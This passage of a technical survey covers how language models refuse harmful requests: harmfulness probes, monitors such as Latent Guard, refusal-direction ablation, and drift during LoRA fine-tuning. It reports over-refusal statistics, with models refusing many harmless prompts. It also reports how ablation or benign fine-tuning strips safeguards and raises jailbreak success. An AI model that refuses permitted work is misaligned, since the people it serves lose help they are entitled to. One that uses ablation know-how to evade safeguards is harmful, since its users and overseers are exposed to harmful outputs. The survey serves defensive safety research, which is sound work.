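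The explanation of the first case also needs qualifying. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared harmless *XSTest* prompts that models had refused with ones they had answered. The refused prompts scored higher for recognised harm, though still lower than openly harmful prompts. Some over-refusal may therefore begin with the model partly mistaking a harmless prompt for a harmful one. But these scores come from just before the answer, where harm and refusal are harder to separate, so they don't directly contradict the earlier result.

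The harmfulness signal can also return during the answer. Chua and colleagues averaged hidden states over the first 32 answer tokens and found a strong signal even for reworded requests that had produced little signal before the answer. But by then the model is processing its own harmful text, so the measurement reflects the answer as well as the request.

Training a LoRA adapter to raise the recognition and refusal signals together on harmful requests reduced average attack success by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B. The training also included written refusals, so linking the two signals may not explain the whole improvement.

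### A monitor for the harmfulness signal

If a model recognises harm in requests that it still answers, developers can use that signal to catch those requests. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard, which checks whether the hidden state at the request's last token is closer to the harmful group than to the harmless group. If it is, the system can stop the answer. The monitor needs no second language model because it uses hidden states the chat model has already computed.

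Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of prompts that try to persuade Qwen2 to comply, compared with 17.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. It was also good at identifying harmless requests that models had refused. Across all the tests, it was competitive with Llama Guard but not always better.

A monitor of this kind may respond to wording instead of harm. The request's last token varies, unlike the template's, so if most harmful examples end in a word and most harmless ones in a full stop, the difference in means will include the difference between a word and a full stop. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the final token explained the projections onto the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Punctuation is unlikely to explain why adding the direction changes "No" to "Certainly", but it could inflate a monitor's accuracy.

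In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what probes learn from the end of a prompt. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on new requests from the collections it was trained on, but recognised only 29% of HarmBench prompts as harmful. A shift in the best threshold for separating harmful from harmless requests may explain part of this drop, since Cao and colleagues' probes still ranked requests from unfamiliar collections fairly well.

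The researchers then replaced the harmful content in the prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on the original AdvBench prompts correctly classified only 20.6% of the new versions as harmless. When the researchers reworded these prompts, accuracy rose to 96%. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe *XSTest* prompts as harmful, which include the question about killing a Python process. Simple classifiers based on short sequences of words did almost as well as the probes on familiar data.

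### Readable information may go unused

A probe can correctly detect harm from information that the model may not use to refuse. Suppose harmful requests have an average hidden state of (4, 5), harmless ones average (1, 0), and later layers compute refusal only from the first number. A probe could separate the groups perfectly using the second number, but setting that number to zero would not affect refusal.

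To show that recognising a harmful request leads a model to refuse it, an experiment must change one part of the model and measure the effect on later parts.

### From attention to the MLPs

Weng and colleagues looked for this path in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In each layer, they studied the vectors that the attention module and the MLP module add to the residual stream. To measure recognition, they trained a probe on each module's output. To measure refusal, they converted the hidden state into token scores z(t), as if no more layers followed, and computed

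S = log Σ exp z(t) over refusal tokens − log Σ exp z(t) over compliance tokens

S is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the refusal tokens' total probability to the other group's. If the two groups are equally likely before an MLP processes a harmful request, and refusal tokens are 20 times as likely afterwards, S rises from 0 to about 3. The researchers call this change in S "refusal writing". If the same MLP raised S by 0.5 for harmless requests, its refusal writing specific to harmful requests would be 2.5.

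In all 36 models, probes separated harmful from harmless requests better in the attention outputs than in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. The gap was largest in the early layers. Adding the early attention outputs to the residual stream also made the two groups easier to separate there, while adding the MLP outputs made little difference. In all 18 chat models, however, the MLPs added more of the refusal signal specific to harmful requests than attention did, mostly near the end of the network.

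To test whether the two stages are connected, the researchers paired each harmless request with a similar harmful one. They ran the harmless request normally and recorded the MLP outputs. Next, they replaced the attention outputs in some middle layers with those from the harmful request. Finally, they repeated the replacement but restored the recorded outputs of selected MLPs, most or all of them in later layers. With reasoning switched off, the models refused this many of 100 harmless requests:

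| Model | Normal run | Attention replaced | Attention replaced, MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the models, the harmful request's attention outputs caused extra refusals, and restoring the MLPs removed most of them. The effect was absent in Qwen3.5-9B, so the path may differ between models.

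A control experiment on new request pairs compared MLPs and attention at the same later layers. Restoring the MLPs removed 26.5% of the shift towards refusal in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3 and 82.8% in Gemma. Restoring attention removed 19.2% in Gemma and increased the shift in the other two models. Restoring randomly chosen later MLPs also reduced the shift, but by less. For harmless requests in Gemma, a random set removed 73.5% of the shift, compared with 82.3% for the selected set. The results therefore support a general role for later MLPs more than a specific role for the selected layers. The replaced attention outputs also carried the harmful request's topic and wording, so harmfulness may not have been the only cause of the shift.

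Writing may appear concentrated near the end of the network partly because of how it is measured. S depends on the probability of particular words, and the last layers finalise the prediction of the next word, which is why Arditi and colleagues excluded them from their search. Some late MLPs may therefore be converting a refusal already computed in earlier layers into specific words.

Weng and colleagues also used the two measurements to decide, before the answer begins, whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. They tested this on eight models, mainly with jailbreaks that had worked before and harmless requests the models had refused. Attack success fell from 96% to 35%, and refusal of those harmless requests fell from 89% to 56%. Always adding a safety reminder lowered attack success to 30% but left refusal of the harmless requests at 85%. Using both measurements also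 gave a lower average error than using either alone.

### What base models already separate

The hidden states of base models separate harmful from harmless requests, even though these models have had no safety training. Lee and colleagues fitted probes on three base models and on the aligned models built from them. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on the aligned models, so alignment added little. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.834 to 0.846 on the same prompts, so much of the separation in both groups could come from vocabulary.

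An informal study by Maruyama and Pace, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, gives a similar warning. They followed OLMo 3 7B through training and found AUROCs of about 0.9 or more almost from the start, when its weights were still nearly random. When they had a language model reword the test prompts, the AUROCs early in training were only about 0.6 to 0.8, but they rose as training went on. This suggests that before safety training, the model already learns something about harm beyond vocabulary, but the finding needs confirmation.

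Weng and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models suggests that safety training strengthens refusal writing by the MLPs. This writing increased in all 18 pairs after post-training, while probes did not become systematically better at detecting harm. The median share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. The researchers had read the base models without a chat template, which could have affected the comparison. When they gave both models the same input in six pairs, MLP writing still increased in every pair, but its distribution over the layers varied.

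Safety training could create this link by adding new features or by using existing ones differently. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in Gemma-2-2B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model to get 65,536 features learned before any safety training. They then identified the features that were more active on harmful than on harmless requests, separately for the base model and the chat model, and tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from each set.

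| | 64 features from the chat model's activity | 64 features from the base model's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after ablation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Ablating the direction built from the chat model's active features produced harmful answers about as often as ablating the original refusal direction. All 64 of these features already existed in the base model, but only 5 were among the 64 that responded most to harmful requests there. Safety training had changed the conditions under which existing features became active, which the study calls feature drift.

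The evidence for reuse is incomplete. A cosine of 0.51 means the rebuilt direction accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The rest could include features that the autoencoder missed or that safety training created. The refusal experiment also covered only one small model. But the evidence fits the earlier finding that chat models' refusal directions already respond to harmful requests in base models. If safety training mainly connects existing recognition of harmful requests to refusal, later training could weaken that connection without removing the recognition. Studies of benign fine-tuning report this pattern.

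### Refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so whether it refuses can depend on what it writes there. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this in four open models by scoring answers to the same prompt for compliance after different chains of thought. In all four models, the scores for many prompts varied much less among answers that followed the same chain than among all answers to the prompt, so the outcome was not always settled before the reasoning began.

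To find when the outcome became settled, the study then cut chains off after successive sentences and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. The first sentence often decided the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, while the outcome became settled more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. These results come from 32 prompts per model, chosen because the answer depended strongly on the chain. Many other prompts led to a refusal every time.

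Small differences in the first sentence of a model's reasoning could have a large effect. For a request about identity theft, the DeepSeek model refused all 15 times when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to commit the crime. When it began as if working out the method for itself, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1. The same openings had similar effects in another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so both models may have learned these associations from those outputs.

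Weng and colleagues measured the two signals during reasoning in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Harm stayed readable throughout, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning. MLP refusal writing was weak at the three points they sampled within the reasoning, then rose sharply just before the answer. Refusal writing measures the probability of words such as those that open a refusal. These words rarely come next in the middle of reasoning, even if the model has already written that it should decline, so the late rise does not mean that the model decides only at the end.

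*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models it tested, but less reliably than in models that answer immediately. Ablation also typically reduced scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30% in relative terms. The written reasoning may partly explain why ablation is less reliable, because later tokens can draw on a sentence in favour of refusing even after an experimenter has removed the direction. The effect is also harder to measure because stock refusal phrases are less reliable for identifying refusals in reasoning models, according to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026).

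## Drift of the refusal direction during adapter training

If refusal depends on a direction in the hidden states, fine-tuning could weaken refusal by changing that direction. To test this, researchers extract the refusal direction before and after training an adapter. The two directions usually differ, and the angle between them is called drift. But fine-tuning can also weaken refusal without any drift, or strengthen it even when the direction drifts.

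### Rotation, shrinkage and shift

Suppose that at one layer, harmless requests have an average hidden state of (0, 0) and harmful ones an average of (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The refusal direction is (1, 0), the separation along it is 4, and a threshold of 2 lies midway between the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of harmful requests fall below the threshold. Fine-tuning could then move the averages in three ways, and "the direction changed" might describe any of them:

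| Change | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Cosine of new and old direction | Separation along old direction | Harmful requests below old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 4 | 2% |
| Rotation | (0, 0) | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 4 | 2% |
| Shrinkage | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Shift | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 50% |

After the rotation, the difference in means is (4, 3), with length 5. Its cosine with the old direction is 4/5 = 0.8, so the direction has drifted by about 37 degrees. However, the activations for harmful requests have the same component along the old direction as before. If later layers computed refusal only from that component, the model would refuse as often as before.

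Shrinkage and shift both leave the cosine at 1, so measuring drift would not reveal them. A new threshold could recover more of the lost accuracy after the shift than after the shrinkage. After the shift, a threshold of 0 would again miss only 2% of harmful requests. After the shrinkage, even the best threshold, 1, would miss 16% of harmful requests and flag 16% of harmless ones.

Real models show both shrinkage and shifts. Cao and colleagues found shrinkage after benign fine-tuning. Where refusal had weakened, harmful and harmless prompts kept a median of only 43% of their separation along the aligned model's refusal direction. Lee and colleagues found something closer to a shift after training on harmful examples. A probe fitted on the aligned model still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well (AUROC 0.75 to 0.995), but in 49 of 72 tests it classified no more than 60% of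 prompts correctly at its old threshold. A new threshold set on harmless prompts gave accuracies between 45% and 97%, so the change was not always a pure shift.

Detecting all three changes takes two kinds of measurement, which Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, call anchored and comparative. An anchored analysis keeps the aligned model's directions and measures how the fine-tuned model's hidden states lie along them, which reveals shrinkage and shift. A comparative analysis extracts the directions again and measures how far they have turned. The two are linked. If r′ is the new difference in means and θ the drift, the gap between the groups along the old direction is

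|r′| cos θ

This is 5 × 0.8 = 4 after the rotation and 2 × 1 = 2 after the shrinkage. The cosine is only one of the two factors.

### How an adapter changes the component along r

Each module adds to the residual stream through a final matrix W, either the attention output matrix or the MLP down matrix. Let x be the input to W in the aligned model and x′ its input in the fine-tuned model. With an update ΔW on that matrix, the module's output changes by

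(W + ΔW)x′ − Wx = ΔWx′ + W(x′ − x)

For a LoRA adapter, ΔW = sBA, where s is the constant that sets the correction's strength. Taking the dot product with the unit vector r̂ gives the change along the refusal direction:

s r̂ · (BAx′) + r̂ · W(x′ − x)

The term s r̂ · (BAx′) is the adapter's own output along r̂. The term r̂ · W(x′ − x) is the frozen matrix's response to an altered input, and it can be large even where no adapter is attached. Adding both terms over all the modules up to a layer gives the total change there. (In some models, such as Gemma 2, the module's output is rescaled before it joins the residual stream, so the sum needs an adjustment.)

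At rank one, the adapter's own term is s(r̂ · b)(a · x′), where a is the read vector and b the write vector. Suppose the inputs to an adapted matrix average (0, 1) for harmless requests and (2, 1) for harmful ones, and s is 1. Three small adapters would then produce the three changes in the earlier example:

| Read vector a | Write vector b | Added to harmful mean | Added to harmless mean | Result |
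|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | Rotation |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | Shrinkage |
| (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | Shift |

The adapters that cause shrinkage and shift have the same write vector b, so comparing b with the refusal direction can't distinguish them. They differ in which inputs activate them. An adapter that adds the same vector on every request doesn't change the difference in means, so its drift is zero however much it lowers the component along r̂.

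The MLPs' response to altered inputs matters most for adapters applied only to attention. Such an adapter doesn't update the MLP matrices, so it can change what the MLPs add along r̂ only by changing their inputs. In the chat models that Weng and colleagues studied, the later MLPs added most of the refusal signal. Inspecting only an attention adapter's matrices could therefore miss much of its effect on refusal.

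### Drift by layer and epoch

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured drift in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices for ten epochs. The benign training data consisted of 6,659 worked solutions to reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues from Alpaca. At checkpoints during training, they recomputed the difference in means at the prompt's final token for every layer and computed its cosine similarity with the original.

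The direction drifted in all three models, most in the first epoch and progressively less in later ones. The paper gives illustrative cosines of 0.75 after one epoch and 0.70 after ten, or angles of 41 and 46 degrees. Du and colleagues attribute the large early change to the training loss, which is highest at the start and so produces the largest weight updates.

Cao and colleagues also saw an early change, but in separation rather than angle. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, separation at the template's last token had halved by step 25 of 200, when harmful compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase.

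In the two Llama models, drift grew with depth. In Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers, but drift was also strong in the deep layers. The derivation above suggests some growth with depth, since changes made in earlier layers carry into later ones. The angle also depends on the length of the refusal vector, because the same perpendicular change turns a short vector further than a long one.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found a different pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They used ReFT, which freezes the weights and trains small low-rank edits to the hidden states. They tracked a cone of several refusal directions and defined its drift as 1 minus the average cosine between matched directions in the old and new cones. Of the five layers they report, drift was highest at layer 16 (0.31) and lowest at layers 8 and 24 (0.21 and 0.22). A drift of 0.31 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.69, close to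 the figure in Du and colleagues' illustration.

The drift at layer 16 also built up more evenly, reaching 0.07 after 100 steps, 0.13 after 200 and 0.31 after 1,000. Over the same run, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%, and the length of the hidden states' projection onto the old directions fell by 32%. The harmful requests' hidden states had been spread almost equally over the cone's four directions, but after training nearly half of the total lay along one of them.

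### What the re-extracted direction represents

Drift of this size is probably not sampling noise, because new samples of prompts gave almost the same directions in Gemma-2-9B. But the vectors extracted during training may no longer control refusal, and Du and colleagues do not report ablation or addition tests that would check this.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a training method that repeatedly ablates the refusal direction so that the model learns to refuse without it. An early version updated the direction during training, but the updated directions were very unstable and had trouble passing the addition and ablation tests, so the method went back to using a direction computed in advance.

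*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also change the layer and token position where the selection procedure finds the refusal direction. A low cosine similarity between the original and new directions at a fixed layer could therefore mean that the same mechanism now uses a different direction, that it has moved to another layer or token position, or that the new vector no longer controls refusal.

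### ProCon, a penalty on changed projections

Du and colleagues suspected that drift was one cause of the lost refusals, so they designed a training method, ProCon, to limit it. Before training, they run the aligned model on each training example and record the projection z₀ = r̂ · h of every answer token's hidden state at every layer. During training, the same token has a new projection z, and ProCon adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

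loss = ordinary loss + λ(z − z₀)², combined over tokens and layers

λ sets the strength of the penalty. With r̂ = (1, 0), moving an answer token from (3, 1) to (2, 5) gives a penalty of (2 − 3)² = 1 before multiplying by λ. The much larger movement in the other coordinate, from 1 to 5, adds nothing to the penalty, so the model still has room to learn its task.

This penalty does not directly penalise drift. In the earlier example, rotation moves the harmful mean from (4, 0) to (4, 3), but its projection onto the old direction stays at 4, so the penalty is zero. A shift changes the projections of both groups, so it always incurs a penalty. Shrinkage changes only the harmful group's projections, so the penalty is zero if the training data contain only harmless requests. ProCon also constrains the answer tokens, while Du and colleagues measure drift at the end of the prompt.

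Even so, ProCon brought the cosines closer to 1 in all three models, most of all in the deep layers. The penalty must do this indirectly. It may keep the weights closer to their original values, for example, or changes along r̂ in one layer may contribute to rotation in the next.

With a constant penalty, setting λ to 1 or 2 protected refusal better but reduced the gain on the task, while setting it to 0.1 or 0.2 left the task almost unaffected but protected refusal less. Since most drift comes early, Du and colleagues tried starting with a strong penalty, then training for ten epochs without one. The two Llama models needed about four epochs of the strong penalty, and Qwen2 needed about sixteen.

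Extra training does not explain the benefit, because ordinary fine-tuning for the same total number of epochs weakened safety further without improving task performance. Keeping a very light penalty after the strong phase had no consistent effect.

The full method also adds 1,000 safety examples, which make up about 6% of the training data. Du and colleagues reason that harmless training requests all lie on one side of the refusal direction, so the penalty also needs examples from the harmful side. This reasoning is consistent with the shrinkage case above. With the safety examples, the models needed only half as many epochs of the strong penalty.

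### Results in three models

Du and colleagues measured attack success as the average across six tests, two with plain harmful requests and four with jailbreaks. They used phrase matching to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Task accuracy is the share of 500 new reasoning problems that the model solved.

| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before training | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
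| After ordinary LoRA training | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| After full ProCon | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |
| Task accuracy before training | 41.6% | 73.6% | 63.4% |
| After ordinary LoRA training | 66.0% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| After full ProCon | 67.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |

The full method prevented most of the rise in attack success. Accuracy under ProCon and ordinary training differed by at most one point, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points. When the training data for Llama-2 included some harmful examples, the method also lowered attack success from 67.1% to 15.2%.

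A second measure shows the same pattern, which matters because phrase matching can exaggerate such changes. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and Llama-2's average rose from 1.20 before training to 3.33 after ordinary training, but only to 1.44 with full ProCon. Results differed widely between tests. For plain requests from AdvBench, Llama-2's attack success rate was 1.8% before training, 30.9% after ordinary training and 2.7% with ProCon. For PAIR, which writes a separate jailbreak for each request, the rates were 32%, 68% and 48%.

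Du and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. This omission matters because safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests, which would not show up in a score on reasoning problems.

### How much of the benefit comes from the penalty

The safety examples can protect refusal without any penalty, since they train the model on safe answers. These are the attack success rates for each combination that the study tested:

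| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Constant light penalty | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Safety examples only | 35.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Light penalty and safety examples | 17.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% |
| Strong early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The evidence that the penalty matters is strong for Llama-2. The strong early penalty alone lowered attack success by 41 percentage points, and the safety examples alone lowered it by 26. Together they lowered it by 48, so their effects overlap, but adding the penalty to the safety examples still lowered it by a further 22 points. When the researchers trained the same model on GSM8K, safety examples alone lowered attack success only from 51.4% to 40.6%, while the full method lowered it to 9.5%.

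The results for Llama-3 are less clear. The constant light penalty barely helped, but adding safety examples to it lowered attack success from 62.7% to 12.5%. SWAT, an earlier method that shifts more of the learning to modules whose changes do less damage to safety, reached 11.0% with the same examples and no penalty on projections. Full ProCon reached 9.2%. The safety examples may account for most of the improvement, but the penalty's contribution can't be determined without a run that added only those examples.

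Du and colleagues also compared applying a constant penalty to every layer with applying it only to the last. In Llama-2, attack success was 28.8% with every layer constrained and 48.3% with only the last constrained. The rates were 36.3% and 46.1% for Qwen2, and 62.7% and 69.7% for Llama-3. Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction forms gradually as each layer builds on those before it. The result also fits the derivation, in which later layers respond to inputs that earlier adapters have already changed. However, penalizing 32 layers restrains the model more than penalizing one, which could produce the same pattern even if the layers were independent.

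### From a successful remedy to a cause

Du and colleagues argue that because ProCon reduces drift and preserves refusal, drift is a key cause of the loss of refusal. This does not isolate the effect of drift, because ProCon's penalty also directly opposes shift and, with safety examples, shrinkage, either of which could weaken refusal by itself. The penalty may also make all changes to the model smaller, and any method that keeps a model close to its starting point will tend to preserve both its refusals and its refusal direction.

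*RefusalGuard* includes a cleaner test of the penalty, though not of drift. Its penalty applies to the part of each hidden-state edit that lies in the span of the aligned model's refusal directions. The comparison is the same training with the penalty's weight λ set to zero, in Llama-3.1-8B:

| λ | Projection onto old directions | Drift | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41% | 0.781 |
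| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.749 |

A stronger penalty steadily lowered attack success, even though the penalty itself used no safety examples. But the projection and the drift improved together at every step, so the table can't show which of them preserved refusal. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also didn't apply an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen directions, which would show whether the refusal directions matter more than others.

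### Refusal can improve while the direction turns

Models with similar drift can lose different amounts of refusal, so drift alone does not explain the loss. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found a clear example in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. In some runs they added 500 examples to each task, 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that look harmful. They used these examples either to train the model on written refusals and helpful answers or to keep its token scores close to those of the aligned model, a form of distillation.

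The table gives averages over three task orders. The HarmBench classifier scored attack success on 240 harmful prompts. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on difficult harmless prompts from *OR-Bench*.

| Model and training | Cosine with aligned direction | Length of r | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, aligned | 1 | 2.89 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 2.08 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
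| With written answers | 0.718 | 2.44 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| With distillation | 0.976 | 2.92 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3, aligned | 1 | 2.77 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 0.891 | 2.43 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With written answers | 0.827 | 2.51 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 0.995 | 2.79 | 4.9% | 74.9% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with written answers turned the direction by almost the same angle, 43 and 44 degrees, but attack success was 69.6% in one case and 1.0% in the other. In Llama-3, the model whose direction turned the most was the safest. Distillation kept the direction almost fixed, but in Mistral the distilled model still complied with about half of harmful requests, as the aligned model had.

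Accounting for the length of r does not remove the exception. Multiplying the length by the cosine approximates the gap along the old direction. In Mistral, this gap fell to 53% of its original size after training on the tasks alone and to 61% after training with written answers. In Llama-3, it fell to 78% and 75%, respectively. Neither rotation nor this gap separates the models that lost refusal from those that gained it, although the calculation leaves out shift and the spread within each group.

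These results also seem to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that safety examples help stabilise the direction. This may be because Du and colleagues combined the examples with ProCon's penalty, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not use.

Drift could still cause the loss if it damages the original refusal mechanism in both cases and the written refusals then build a new one. An ablation test in Llama-3 gives this explanation some support. When the researchers ablated each model's own newly extracted direction, 69% of refusals disappeared in the aligned model and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after training with written answers. Refusal in that last model no longer depended much on the direction at the layer where the researchers measured it.

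After training on the tasks alone, the refusal direction in Llama-3 had turned by 27 degrees, but ablating it still removed 65% of the remaining refusals. It controlled refusal about as well as before, yet the model refused fewer harmful requests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* shows that the aligned model's direction can also remain usable after fine-tuning, since adding it back strengthened a fine-tuned model against one type of attack. Both results suggest that harmful requests activate a working mechanism less strongly, which is closer to shrinkage or shift than to rotation. The comparison is unclear for Mistral because ablation removed only 42% of refusals even in the aligned model.

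Safety training also rotates the refusal direction. Hongzhe Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that base models and their post-trained versions had different refusal directions, with limited transfer between them. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, three kinds of safety training each produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other two. One of them, a form of preference optimisation, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on the StrongREJECT prompts from 65.5% to 1.2%. A change in the direction's angle can therefore accompany a large increase in refusal as well as a large decrease.

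More targeted experiments could separate these explanations. One would repeat ProCon with random directions in place of r̂, scaling the penalty to restrain the model equally. If refusal survived just as well, the benefit would come from limiting change in general. Another would run both models on the same harmful request and set the fine-tuned model's hidden state along r̂ to the aligned model's value. This would undo shrinkage and shift along r̂ but leave everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If refusals returned, rotation could not have stopped them. Lee and colleagues restored refusals after harmful fine-tuning, but they did so by replacing the whole hidden state at a layer, which reverses all three changes at once.

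## What benign fine-tuning leaves intact and what it weakens

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the developers prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. These are the shares of answers that received a 5:

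| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

These figures are not directly comparable with harmful compliance, because an answer that gives partial help can get a lower rating. Each model has two starting rates because the researchers used a different system prompt for each dataset. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

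Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations but tested neither. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, which safety training has to balance. Further training on helpful answers alone could tip the model towards answering everything.

### What forgetting predicts

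Fine-tuning could make a model forget its safety training in two ways. The model could lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so that a question about robbing a bank produces hidden states much like those for a question about opening an account. Or it could keep the distinction but stop refusing harmful requests. The refusal rate alone can't show which has happened, but the repairs differ. In the first case, the model would have to relearn which requests are harmful, while in the second it would only have to relearn to refuse the requests that its hidden states still distinguish as harmful.

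Probes can test for the first form. If the model has lost the distinction, a probe for harmfulness should separate harmful from harmless requests less well after fine-tuning, and the decline should be greatest in the models that refuse least. A lost habit and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness would both leave the distinction in place, so probing can't distinguish these two explanations.

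There was already some reason to doubt that fine-tuning would erase the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Base models make this distinction before any safety training, and Weng and colleagues found that post-training mainly strengthened the writing of refusals. A model could therefore lose all the effects of its safety training and still separate the requests about as well as its base model does.

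### One probe for 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues ran this test on eight aligned models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Only one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for every model on each of five datasets with three random seeds, producing 120 fine-tuned versions. They also fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on three of the datasets, producing 18 more.

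Of the five datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions and answers, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Every run used 1,600 training examples. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, the study's threshold for weakened refusal, in 84 of the 138 versions.

The researchers fitted the probes on each aligned model, froze their weights and thresholds, and applied them to the same layer and token position of the fine-tuned model. A frozen probe tests whether the distinction is still readable in the same way as before, whereas a new probe fitted to each fine-tuned model would show only that it is still readable in some way.

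Retention is the separation (d′) in the fine-tuned model divided by the separation in the aligned model. If d′ falls from 5 to 3, retention is 0.6. The study summarises each model by its median retention over the second half of the network's layers, excluding the last few.

### The distinction survives at the end of the request

At the request's last token, the frozen probes worked as well after fine-tuning as before. Across all 138 versions, AUROC was at least 0.9987, accuracy at the original threshold was at least 97.7%, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. Retention was 1.03 even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests after training on Code-Alpaca.

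Retention at this token also had almost no relation to the loss of refusal. The Spearman rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance was 0.16, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (both always rise together). When the researchers averaged the hidden states over all the request's tokens, retention fell slightly as compliance rose, but never below 0.90.

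This held even though the hidden states had moved. Where refusal had weakened, hidden states at the request's last token had typically moved by about half the distance (a median of 0.54) between the aligned model's averages for the two groups. Suppose those averages are (4, 0) and (0, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0, 2) to every hidden state. Each hidden state moves by half the distance between the averages, but a probe that uses only the first number gives the same scores as before.

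Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, describe a similar split between detecting harmful requests and refusing them in three models that accept spoken requests. After benign fine-tuning, the models still detected harmful content, but their refusals weakened. In the worst case, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning doesn't change the audio encoder, so the encoder's output loses nothing, but that alone doesn't guarantee that the language model receiving this output still separates harmful from harmless requests. Roh and colleagues also assert that text models differ because fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal. Results from the 138 text models contradict this, at least for detection as measured by a linear probe.

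### The change just before the answer

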